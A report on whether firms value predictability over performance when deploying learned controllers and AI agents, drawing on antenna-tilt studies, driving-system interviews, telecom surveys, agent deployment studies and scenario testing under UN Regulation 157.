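# Predictability as a condition for deploying learned controllers and AI agents, and the evidence firms accept for it

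## What a learned controller is and what predictability means

A controller is the part of a machine or network that takes in measurements and chooses the next action, such as how hard a car brakes or how fast a robot arm swings. For most of engineering history, people wrote the rule for that choice by hand. A learned controller is software that uses a rule a computer has fitted to data or found by trial and error. Learned controllers often do better on average than hand-written ones, yet carmakers, telecom firms and robot makers have been slow to deploy them. The usual explanation is that nobody can predict how such a controller will behave or when it will fail. The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks in several steps.

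In this report, performance means how well a system does its task on average. Predictability means how well one can tell in advance what a system will do, what limits it will stay within, and when it will fail. Whether firms put predictability before performance is an empirical question, and answering it requires a fairly exact idea of what predictability would mean to them.

### Two ways to tilt an antenna

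The antennas on a mobile mast point slightly downwards, and an operator can change the angle remotely. Tilting an antenna further down concentrates the signal on a smaller area, so the cell can serve more traffic, but phones at its edge may lose coverage. Tilting it up extends coverage, but cells may then overlap too much, interfere with each other and hand phones back and forth needlessly, as *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (Vannella, Proutiere and colleagues, 2022) describes.

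The traditional solution is a set of thresholds. An expert might write a rule that tilts the antenna up one degree if too many phones at the edge of the cell report a weak signal, tilts it down one degree if too much signal spills into the next cell, and otherwise does nothing. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, collected some 309,000 decisions that a rule-based controller had made on real 4G networks. The controller mostly left the tilt unchanged because the operator wanted a cautious network. They argue that hand-written rules take longer to write and adapt badly as networks grow more complex. But an engineer can still read a rule to find out what it will do in a given cell.

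A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, that probability is always 0 or 1. The expert's thresholds are also a policy. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a small neural network. Its state is four numbers between 0 and 1, for the current tilt, coverage, capacity and signal quality. The network computes a score for each of the three possible actions (up, down, no change), and the scores determine how likely the controller is to take each action.

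The scores come out of reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. A team at Ericsson, Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, did this on a simulator. They ran 500 simulated campaigns of 20 steps each, with antenna heights, starting tilts, distances and traffic drawn at random. At each step the policy raised, lowered or kept the tilt of each of 21 cells, by one degree at a time, and the reward was

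$$R_{t+1} = 1000 \cdot \frac{M_{t+1} - M_t}{M_t}.$$

Here $M$ rises with the share of traffic that has good coverage and quality, and falls with congestion, counting both the cell and its neighbours. A change that raises $M$ by one per cent, from 1.30 to 1.313, gives a reward of 10. Training adjusts the network's weights until its reward estimates are close to the actual rewards. The finished policy then takes the action with the highest estimate, without anyone having specified what a good tilt is.

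On 300 new campaigns in a larger simulated network, the learned policy raised the share of good traffic by 31.6% on average, and the expert rules raised it by 16.3%. The gap is large, but both figures come from a regular grid of masts rather than a city. In 2020, Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues wrote that the prospect of degraded service had kept reinforcement learning from being used on real networks at all. Two years later, Vannella, Proutiere and colleagues cited real networks where it had been used and had brought gains.

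### Why reading the code stops helping

An engineer can read the code of both controllers, and in the expert's version that code includes the thresholds. The learned controller's code multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, sets negative results to zero and repeats. With only the weights changed, the same code would run a controller that did the opposite, and no single weight stands for "coverage at the edge is poor".

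*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of engineers from aviation, carmaking and machine learning who met at a seminar. Conventional hardware obeys physical laws and conventional software obeys logical ones. Engineers have used these laws to build fault models, which describe how a system can go wrong, and they use the fault models to decide what to test. The participants knew of no theory of how learned models operate that was good enough to build fault models from. They concluded that, for now, learned models should be used only in functions whose failure people can accept.

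Randomness is not the main trouble. Developers often freeze a network at the end of training, and a frozen network is plain arithmetic. Small rounding differences between processors aside, the same numbers go in and the same numbers come out. The European aviation regulator, EASA, calls a system deterministic when identical inputs produce identical outputs. The same glossary, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, has a separate entry for predictability: the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of the system's state. Missing information or sheer complexity can limit that forecast even when chance plays no part. (The guidance is provisional, and EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.)

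Running a frozen network shows what it will do on an input one already has, but before deployment an engineer needs to know what it will do on inputs nobody has seen yet. How hard that is depends heavily on the size of the input. Dividing each of the four tilt readings into 100 levels gives 100 million combinations, so a computer could list the action for every one. A camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels has $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible images, which is too many to list. In this respect, a learned tilt controller is a much easier case than a learned driving controller.

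Even the complete list would give only the actions, and operators care about their effects. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* that identical antenna settings can perform very differently from one site to the next because buildings block and reflect the signal. Users also move, and in the set-up of *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026), a base station adjusts its tilt only at intervals, without information on where they will be in between. An engineer can likewise read the expert's rule and still not know how it will affect coverage. But that rule has a history of service, and Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues treat it as safe for that reason.

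Conversely, some random systems are easy to forecast in the way that matters. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time will land heads about 7,000 times in 10,000 tosses, even though no one can be sure how any single toss will land.

### Four things a buyer might be asking for

People use "predictable" to refer to at least four demands, and do not always say which they mean. The table shows what would satisfy each one.

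| Question | Car | Mobile network | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do the same thing twice? | It passes the same parked van with the same gap on every lap of a test track. | Identical readings from a cell bring the same change of tilt. | The arm follows the same path whenever it picks a box from the same spot. |
| Does it stay within known limits? | It never exceeds a set speed near a school. | The tilt stays between 1° and 16°. | The arm never exceeds a set speed while a person stands within reach. |
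| Does it degrade gradually when conditions change? | It slows down as fog thickens. | As traffic outgrows the training data, the gains shrink before any calls drop. | A worn gripper makes it slower before it makes it drop things. |
| Can someone foresee its failures? | Passengers can learn before setting out whether it will cope with the route and the weather. | Engineers can name the cells where the learned policy will do worse than the old rule. | A dispatcher knows which addresses a delivery robot will fail to reach. |

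Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reach a similar division for AI agents after surveying practice in aviation, nuclear power and carmaking. They use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

A system can do well on one row and badly on another. Repeatability takes almost no extra work with a frozen network, but it is less useful than it sounds because no two mornings produce identical readings. An engineer would like nearly identical readings to produce nearly identical behaviour, a property that EASA lists separately as stability. A policy that picks one of three actions cannot be stable everywhere, because somewhere a tiny change in a reading must switch the choice from "up" to "no change".

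Limits are attractive because engineers can impose them from outside without understanding the network. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) gives the range of 1° to 16° in the table. Mendo and colleagues allow only one degree per decision, so that a single wrong decision does little harm. But twenty such decisions in a row can cross the whole range, and limiting the angle does not cap the number of phones that lose their signal.

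The tilt studies give mixed evidence on whether learned controllers degrade gradually. When Mendo and colleagues let their policy keep learning in the test network, the gain peaked at 34.0% at the fourteenth step and declined gently to 32.4% by the twentieth. But Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere warn that policies trained in simulation often fail in the real world because the simulator and the network differ.

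Foreseeing failures is the most demanding of the four, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by a group centred on Valencia and Cambridge, contains the clearest illustration. Six imaginary self-driving cars all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, while for the last two neither winding roads nor fog explains the failures in any simple way. The owner of the first car can keep it off winding roads, but the owner of the last has no similar rule to follow.

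The group turns this into a measure. Take a family $\mathcal{F}$ of forecasters, let each one state the probability $\hat p$ that the system will succeed on a given case, and score the forecast against the outcome $v$ with an error function $S$. Unpredictability is the lowest average error that any forecaster in the family can reach:

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat p, v)\,].$$

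To simplify their example, suppose that one car always succeeds on five of eight equally common kinds of road and always fails on the other three. Someone who knows the road can forecast every journey with zero error. A second car succeeds with probability 0.625 on every kind of road, so the best forecast is always 0.625 and the average squared error is $0.625 \times 0.375 \approx 0.23$. $Q$ also depends on who is forecasting and what information they have. A car that is predictable to an engineer with a fog sensor may be unpredictable to the passenger.

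The group concludes that predictability should take priority over performance, but their example of six cars does not establish this. All six have the same average performance, so the example shows only that predictability is worth having when it requires no sacrifice in that average. It does not settle whether a car that succeeds on 62.5% of journeys and fails only on bends is better than one that succeeds on 90% and fails for no visible reason. Rabanser and colleagues hold that expected failures are preferable to rare but unpredictable ones. They state this as a principle of safety engineering, which leaves open how large a loss of performance a firm would accept for predictability.

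### Neither safe nor explained

A predictable system can still be unsafe or unsuccessful. A car that runs every red light is predictable, and a system that always fails scores zero on the measure above, the best possible value. The Valencia and Cambridge group therefore looks for a balance between predictability and success. An unpredictable system can also be harmless, like a robot vacuum cleaner that wanders about a room in ways nobody could forecast. Safety concerns harm, and its meaning varies between industries. For Aumayr and colleagues, the harm at stake is bad reception, and a tilt controller is safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline whose performance operators already accept, often the controller already in service.

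Explainability also differs from predictability. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, its owner can learn why from an explanation afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is about whether anyone could have known beforehand that it would fail. An insurer's table of accidents by weather and road type may forecast failures well without explaining any of them, and an investigator may fully explain one crash but be unable to predict the next.

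### The working vocabulary

An operating domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the makers intend a system to work. Most promises about a learned controller hold only inside its operating domain, but the domain is hard to specify. Participants in the seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues called the lack of specification and consistency in operating domains a critical issue. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) found so little guidance on defining a domain that it devised its own tables for doing so. EASA uses the term "novelty" for an input that satisfies every listed condition but would fall outside the domain if one more condition were listed. For example, a road covered in wet leaves could be a novelty if the domain specifies rain and speed but not leaves.

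A scenario is a situation with set parameters in which engineers test a system, such as a pedestrian stepping out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A shield checks a controller's actions before they take effect and blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one is judged unfit. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

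### What each kind of evidence could show

Interviews and surveys can show what engineers and buyers say they require, which may differ from what they buy. Scenario tests show behaviour only in situations that somebody thought to describe. A proof can cover every case in a mathematical model, including those nobody thought of, but it is only as useful as the model is accurate. A fallback controller offers known behaviour after a handover, provided that the need for it is detected in time.

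A comparison with the existing controller can show that the new one does no worse on the measured indicators, even if nobody knows what it will do in a particular cell. A firm that accepts such evidence is not really asking for predictability in the full sense. The same is largely true of a firm that accepts certified safety functions, such as an independently checked device that stops a robot when a person comes near, because these limit the harm whatever the learned part does. Operating records are counts of what went wrong in actual use, with the software and roads of that time. For AI agents, repeated runs of one task can show whether an agent does the same thing twice. Held-out cases, which the developers set aside while building and tuning the system, can show whether a forecast of its failures holds up on tasks that were not used to make the forecast.

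## What engineers and buyers say they require

Companies seldom publish their requirements for learned controllers, so researchers have had to ask practitioners, mostly telecom operators' staff, developers of AI agents, and engineers who build automated driving systems.

### Driving systems

For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants worked on learned perception, the software that picks out lanes, cars and pedestrians in sensor data. Separate software uses its output to steer and brake. The researchers recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts, then asked those people for more names.

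Safety was a high priority for these engineers, and some sacrificed other goals for it. One described allowing automated driving only in certain situations, which narrows the operating domain. Another described driving more slowly, because every risk grows with speed. Both choices make the product less useful, but only the first makes it much more predictable, since driving slowly reduces the damage from a crash whether or not anyone foresaw it.

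The engineers rarely expected to forecast exactly what the car would do. For automated parking, one company accepts any final position within a set distance of the wall and the vehicle behind, since the exact spot depends on the sensors and other factors. Another participant thought it very hard to write a precise specification for a whole driving system, so his team runs millions of scenarios and studies the statistics on safety, comfort and function. These firms therefore ask for known limits and good results over many cases, but don't require engineers to foresee each failure.

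*Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) examines how firms try to foresee failures, based on interviews with 13 people at seven companies in Sweden between May and November 2022. Ten of the 13 described a critical scenario as one that could cause harm. Engineers still choose most test scenarios by hand, often by listing a system's known weaknesses and the conditions that would expose them. They also search driving records. One team working on automatic emergency braking collected data from hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving, defined a dangerous event, such as full braking for no reason, and looked for everything that had triggered it.

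The interviewees disagreed about how fully experts can anticipate critical scenarios. One thought that experts might recognise most of them in a confined area and define safe fallbacks for the rest. He cited a Tesla that could not classify a horse-drawn carriage, and thought it reasonable that nobody had tested that case, provided that the car slows down or pulls over when it meets something it does not recognise. Another interviewee thought experts were highly unlikely to manage this even in a limited domain, because flying wheels and other falling objects cause accidents every year and nobody can list every way an object might fall. Two engineers wanted the industry to set an acceptable level of remaining risk, because some scenarios are severe but extremely improbable.

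These engineers will therefore accept unforeseen failures if they are rare and the car responds to them safely, contrary to the popular picture of an industry that refuses to deploy what it cannot predict. But the evidence is thin, because both studies recruited in one country within a year of each other, possibly from some of the same employers. Many of the participants also test or validate systems for a living, and sales or purchasing staff might have given different rankings.

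### Telecom operators

Surveys of operators are larger and more recent, but their questions are less direct. Most use a scale from TM Forum, an industry association, that runs from Level 0 (people do everything) to Level 5 (the network runs itself). At Level 2, parts of the network adjust themselves by fixed rules. At Level 3, some parts adapt to changing conditions, and at Level 4, the network makes decisions using predictions and AI models that keep learning. Automation is "closed-loop" when the system makes a change itself instead of only recommending it to an engineer.

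Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* covers a March 2026 TM Forum report in which 21% of 125 people at 80 companies placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 study with TM Forum, put 6% of operators at Level 4 and found that 22% expected to reach it within three years. Fierce Network also cites an Accenture study that placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's view that most are between Levels 2 and 3. Companies largely grade themselves, and TM Forum has concluded that its own assessment tool is too subjective, so the slow upward trend is easier to believe than any of the percentages.

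The levels also measure how much happens without people, not how much a computer has learned. The hand-written tilt rule from the previous section, for example, could run closed-loop without any learning.

GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, found that about 80% of operators use AI for analysis such as predicting faults, while 39% have closed-loop automation (RCR Wireless, *Five insights from GSMA Intelligence’s new report on AI-era assurance*, 2026). Many operators are evidently more willing to take advice from AI than to let it act. Fear of unpredictable behaviour could explain the gap, as could the difficulty of connecting new software to old networks, which is the reason operators mostly give when researchers ask what holds them back.

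Three surveys allow a rough comparison. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, surveyed 111 people at 82 companies for TM Forum. Brown (2025), in *AIOps Network Operator Survey*, surveyed 84 employees of operators in mid-2025, nearly half of them in the United States. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (autonomous networks) gives more results from the survey of 125 people for the March 2026 report.

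| Survey | How respondents answered | Integration with other systems | Closest item to predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Bushaus | Rated every obstacle | 53% "serious" | Immature technology such as AI: 29% "serious" |
| Brown | Picked the single biggest obstacle | 37% | Accuracy, explainability and trust in AI models: 24% |
| TM Forum | Rated every obstacle | 60% "very challenging" | Immature technology: 33% "very challenging" |

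Integration leads in all three. Amdocs, a software company that helped pay for Brown's survey, nevertheless wrote in *Architecting Autonomous Telco Networks* that the roadblock is trust, not technology. The survey doesn't support this, because trust is in the second-largest category, which also includes accuracy, a matter of performance. The 64% of respondents with no immediate plans for closed-loop automation include people who plan to introduce it in two to three years.

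Brown also asked operators how they build trust in AI decisions, and let them choose several methods. The most common, at 58%, was to increase automation gradually under human oversight while monitoring the network through a digital twin, a simulated copy of it. The survey also found that 55% test changes on a digital twin before applying them to the real network, and 44% set clear rules and boundaries. Methods for explaining the AI's decisions came near the bottom, at 30% or below. Operators seem to care more about monitoring and limiting a system than about understanding it.

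Some of the caution is also financial. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that many parts of the network stop at Level 3 because gaps in the data or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return from Level 4. An executive at Orange told the researchers that forcing Level 4 everywhere made no sense.

Practice has changed somewhat since 2025. In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certifications for progress towards Level 4. Fierce Network reported that T-Mobile's chief technology officer told an industry conference that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a severe winter storm in January 2026. Hand-written rules could also make such adjustments, so the episode mainly shows that one large operator lets automation act in conditions far from normal.

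Attitudes to AI in the telecom industry are mixed in 2026. *Telcos optimistic about AI revenue potential but urge agentic AI caution* (Le Maistre, 2026) reports that 57.5% of 260 people in the industry saw AI as a source of sizeable revenue, and the same percentage thought that nobody had properly addressed the complexities of AI agents in networks. Most respondents to NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* still planned for more spending, with 89% expecting their AI budget to rise within a year, up from 65% in the previous survey. NVIDIA sells AI chips, and most of the other surveys also have a sponsor or partner that sells automation, which is a reason to discount both the enthusiasm and the conclusion that operators need help with trust.

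### AI agents in production

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what developers of AI agents do. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or in a pilot with real users. One interviewed team had an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval, and another had one that helps software engineers sort incidents.

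Three figures from the study have become its headline:

- 68% of deployed agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% fewer than five.
- 74% rely on people to check whether the output is correct.
- 75% of teams do without a formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. They compare versions on live users or ask experts and customers instead.

Each of these figures comes from a different and rather small sample. Every survey question was optional, and 60 people answered the one about steps while 31 answered the one about evaluation. The third figure represents 15 of the 20 interviewed teams. Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% also had a language model judge the output. The 74% therefore measures how many respondents use human checks, and is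 weaker evidence of how much weight they give those checks.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed have their agents follow a workflow that their developers set in advance. The insurance agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order. The incident agent can write bug reports but cannot touch the live system. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints, and it runs that agent in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks on the output. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately accept less capability in exchange for more control.

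There is good evidence that teams deliberately limit how many steps deployed agents run. Research prototypes run for many more, and teams said they set the limits because the problems are complex, long runs take time, and an agent may plan the same task differently on each attempt. Only the last reason is directly about predictability.

The word "trade" is harder to justify, because it implies that the teams know what they are giving up. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to replace, and a team that has not measured its restricted agent can hardly say how much better an unrestricted one would be. A long workflow without checks may also perform worse, since errors accumulate, in which case the limits would improve both predictability and performance.

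The same teams choose models for their performance. Seventeen of the 20 use closed commercial models, which they cannot inspect, typically after trying the most powerful ones they can get and keeping whichever does best on their task. But some accept the extra maintenance of running older models alongside newer ones, because an upgrade can break prompts and tests written around the old model's behaviour.

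Pan and colleagues also report that reliability is the top challenge in development. They base this on a question that 29 people answered, of whom about 11 (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first. That category covers consistent behaviour, but also speed, scale and computing resources. One person (3%) ranked transparency and governance first, a category that includes explaining decisions.

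The sample of 86 leaves out the most relevant firms, those that considered an agent and decided against it, including any that found agents too unpredictable to deploy. The study also describes 2025, when the leading models in the interviews were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Companies now sell consumers agents with far wider authority, and the step limits are probably the most outdated finding. The study presents its results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

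### Why firms want to know in advance

The studies suggest several reasons for valuing predictability. One is that the harm from a failure far outweighs the benefit of a success. Pan and colleagues found teams that released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is available to correct them.

Two firms can want different amounts of foresight about the same software because their liability differs. An interviewee in Song and colleagues' study said that a supplier of driving algorithms has limited responsibility and may concentrate on fixing scenarios it knows are troublesome. The vehicle maker is responsible for everything the vehicle does, so it has to cover all the relevant scenarios in the operating domain.

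Contracts can have a similar effect. At a conference described by Webb and Bushaus, an executive said that Telekom Malaysia promises to repair broadband faults within 24 hours or refund customers. Such a company needs to know how long its repairs will take, and a system that is faster on average but occasionally takes three days could cost it more in refunds. But the executive presented the promise as a spur to automate, and a penalty is a reason to switch if the old process already misses the deadline often.

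Learned components also have to work with the rest of the system. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that a slight error in a learned component may make the whole system break down. Other components depend on its output, so a retrained model can disrupt them even if it scores better on its own. This dependence also makes faults hard to find. Another participant said that when a car misses a target, each module may be working as intended and the problem may be in how they interact.

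Certification is perhaps the most concrete reason. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, calls for definite behaviour. A participant complained that it doesn't allow a requirement that a function be correct in a stated percentage of cases. He thought this was bad reasoning even for ordinary electronics, which don't work perfectly either. European rules for approving automated vehicles, as Song and colleagues summarise them, require a vehicle to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its operating domain. A manufacturer must therefore be able to say which scenarios are foreseeable, whether or not its engineers see value in doing so.

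### What a forecast is worth

An invented example illustrates the first of these reasons. A controller in service earns its owner 100 a day. A learned replacement earns 105, but once in every 1,000 days it causes a failure that costs 6,000. That failure costs 6 a day on average, which reduces the replacement's earnings to 99 a day, so the owner should keep the existing controller.

Now suppose that somebody can tell in advance which day will be the bad one. The owner runs the old controller on that day and the learned one on the other 999, and the average becomes

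$$\frac{999 \times 105 + 100}{1000} = 104.995.$$

The learned controller is no better than before. The forecast alone has added almost 6 a day.

Real warnings miss some failures and give false alarms. If the owner goes back to the old controller on a fraction $f$ of days, and this avoids a fraction $d$ of the failures, the average is

$$105 - 5f - 6(1-d).$$

A warning that goes off on one day in ten and catches half of the failures gives an average of $105 - 0.5 - 3 = 101.5$, which is still more than the old controller gives. A warning that catches every failure but goes off on half of all days gives more, 102.5, because a false alarm loses 5 and a missed failure loses 6,000. A warning that is no better than chance catches failures in proportion to how often it goes off, so $d = f$ and the average is $99 + f$. The owner then does best with $f = 1$, which means never using the learned controller.

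This assumes that the owner knows how often the learned controller fails. A controller that fails on one day in 1,000 has a 37% chance of running for its first 1,000 days without a failure. So after nearly three years of trial without a failure, the owner still could not tell whether the true average is 105 or 99. An operator can collect 1,000 days of operation in one day by running the controller in 1,000 cells, although one day may not include much variety in weather or traffic.

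Test scores can also mislead when the test data overlap with the training data. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker about this problem for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. Cars often record the same routes repeatedly, so nearly identical images can end up in both sets, and the model then scores better than it will on unfamiliar roads. A buyer who doubts a supplier's average for this reason wants a performance figure he can believe, though he may seem to be asking for predictability.

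### Whether predictability comes first

The owner who keeps the old controller because it averages 100 and the new one averages 99 is choosing the higher average, not putting predictability before performance. If a failure cost only 4,000, the learned controller would average 101, though its failures would be just as hard to foresee. An owner who cares only about the average would then switch, while one who puts predictability first would not. Some owners would also refuse because a single loss of 4,000 would ruin them. They need a limit on their losses, which insurance could provide without anyone having to forecast the failures.

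The researchers did not ask the engineers and operators in these studies to make such a choice. Song and colleagues asked about finding and using critical scenarios, and Brown asked about obstacles, plans and ways of building trust. Pan and colleagues' finding that teams trade capability for control comes closest, but it is their interpretation of how teams described their designs, and it does not include an estimate of how much capability the teams gave up.

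What firms buy gives some indication of what they would say they require. A participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues said he had always struggled with whether to trust satellite positioning and maps. He wanted suppliers to show him a study proving that their product met a given safety level, but in his experience none ever had. His company still has to choose a supplier, which he called a leap of faith. Developers who build agents on models they cannot inspect are in much the same position, as are operators who buy AI network products on a promise of higher throughput.

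This evidence does not establish that firms will give up average performance simply to know what a system will do. Most of the cases better fit a weaker claim, that firms first want a limit on how bad the outcomes can be and then choose the best performer within it. They set that limit through a narrow operating domain, a fixed workflow or a person who approves each change. Even this pattern may partly reflect who took part in the studies. The car studies lean towards people whose job is to worry about failures, which would exaggerate the demand for predictability, while the agent study includes only teams that went ahead with an agent, which would understate it.

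## Tests in chosen driving scenarios and in simulation

The most direct way to measure how often a learned driving controller crashes is to let it drive and count its crashes, but measuring the rate of fatal crashes this way takes far too long to inform the decision to release the controller.

### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took the death rate on American roads as their yardstick, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has exactly this rate, so that $\lambda = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile, and that deaths occur independently. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet at the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

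$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance, according to a passage that Smith (2018) quoted to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. The website Driverless Future objects that the 1.09 figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and a single crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes gives 291 million miles, which hardly changes the conclusion.

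Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. After one death, it needs about 435 million miles in all to support the same claim. Measuring an improvement takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists two such estimates. RAND, which published Kalra and Paddock's report, estimated 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, estimated 30 billion to show a 99.9% improvement. The paper criticises both for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the 275 million miles needed without a death falls to about 4 million without an injury.

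Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* reports well over 100 million miles by its driverless taxis. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the cars and the conditions stay the same, and each software update makes that less true. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, acknowledges that the assumption is normally wrong and adds that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the miles only add to confidence they already have, much of it from scenario tests.

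### One cut-in, step by step

In a cut-in, another car moves into the automated car's lane a short distance ahead. Engineers first describe the scenario in words: on a straight motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves across without changing its speed.

Testers then choose which quantities can vary, and how far. In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) varied four quantities in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The automated car travelled at 20 to 130 km/h and the other car at 10 to 120 km/h. The other car moved sideways at 0.1 to 3 metres per second, and the initial gap was 0 to 60 metres.

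Each run uses one value from each range. Steps of 10 km/h, 0.1 metres per second and 1 metre give 142,740 runs, counting only those in which the automated car is the faster of the two. At five minutes each, these runs would take sixteen months on a test track operated day and night. Five more yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, would raise the total to about 4.6 million. Engineers therefore do most of these runs in simulation.

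The usual measure of danger is time to collision, which is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other car at 64 km/h, the gap closes at 10 metres per second, so a gap of 15 metres gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

Finally, the test needs a pass criterion. UN Regulation No. 157 has one for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the treaty records of the United Nations. In the text from UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the system must avoid a collision if

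$$\text{time to collision} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6 \text{ m/s}^2} + 0.35 \text{ s}$$

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The first term is the margin needed to lose that speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. The rule applies only if the other car holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

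At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. The automated car must therefore avoid a collision if the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead. A collision after a cut-in at 10 metres does not break this rule, although the system must stay switched on and keep trying to reduce the danger. For this one manoeuvre, under the stated conditions, the approved car is predictable in the sense that an engineer can say in advance which cut-ins it should handle without a collision.

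Alms and colleagues compared several driver models on this manoeuvre. One that follows the formula in Regulation 157 crashed in 15% of the low-speed runs and 21% of the high-speed ones, while SUMO's own model crashed in 3% and 10%. The grid includes violent swerves as often as gentle lane changes, so these figures are not crash rates for real roads.

The difference between the models comes partly from an error in the simulator. In SUMO, the car behind reacts the instant another car starts to change lanes, however slowly that car moves, whereas a real system needs time to detect the movement. The simulated car therefore looks safer than a real one would be. Alms and colleagues could find the cause because they had other models to compare with and only a few variables to check. Such an error would be harder to find in a simulator that also generates camera images, because it could be in many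 more places.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 also requires, more generally, that the system do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. It provides two mathematical models of such a driver to help decide which crashes the driver could prevent. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both against 38 real cut-ins in which American drivers had braked just in time. They removed the driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over.

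The first model starts to perceive a cut-in once the other car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 1.15 seconds to respond, and brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. It generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

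The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model. All 38 events were near-crashes, so they included only human drivers who avoided a crash, and some equally careful drivers might have crashed in the same situations. The large disagreement between the two models is more troubling, because a cut-in can count as preventable under one and unpreventable under the other. The requirement to be "as safe as a careful human" can therefore be stricter or looser depending on which model the assessor uses.

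### Where the cases come from

The engineers interviewed in Sweden mostly chose critical scenarios by hand, starting from weaknesses they already knew about. Song and colleagues review research that draws scenarios from other sources. One group used language-processing software to reconstruct crashes from written accident reports, then ran the reconstructions in simulation. But accident reports mostly describe human drivers' mistakes, and a learned controller may make different ones.

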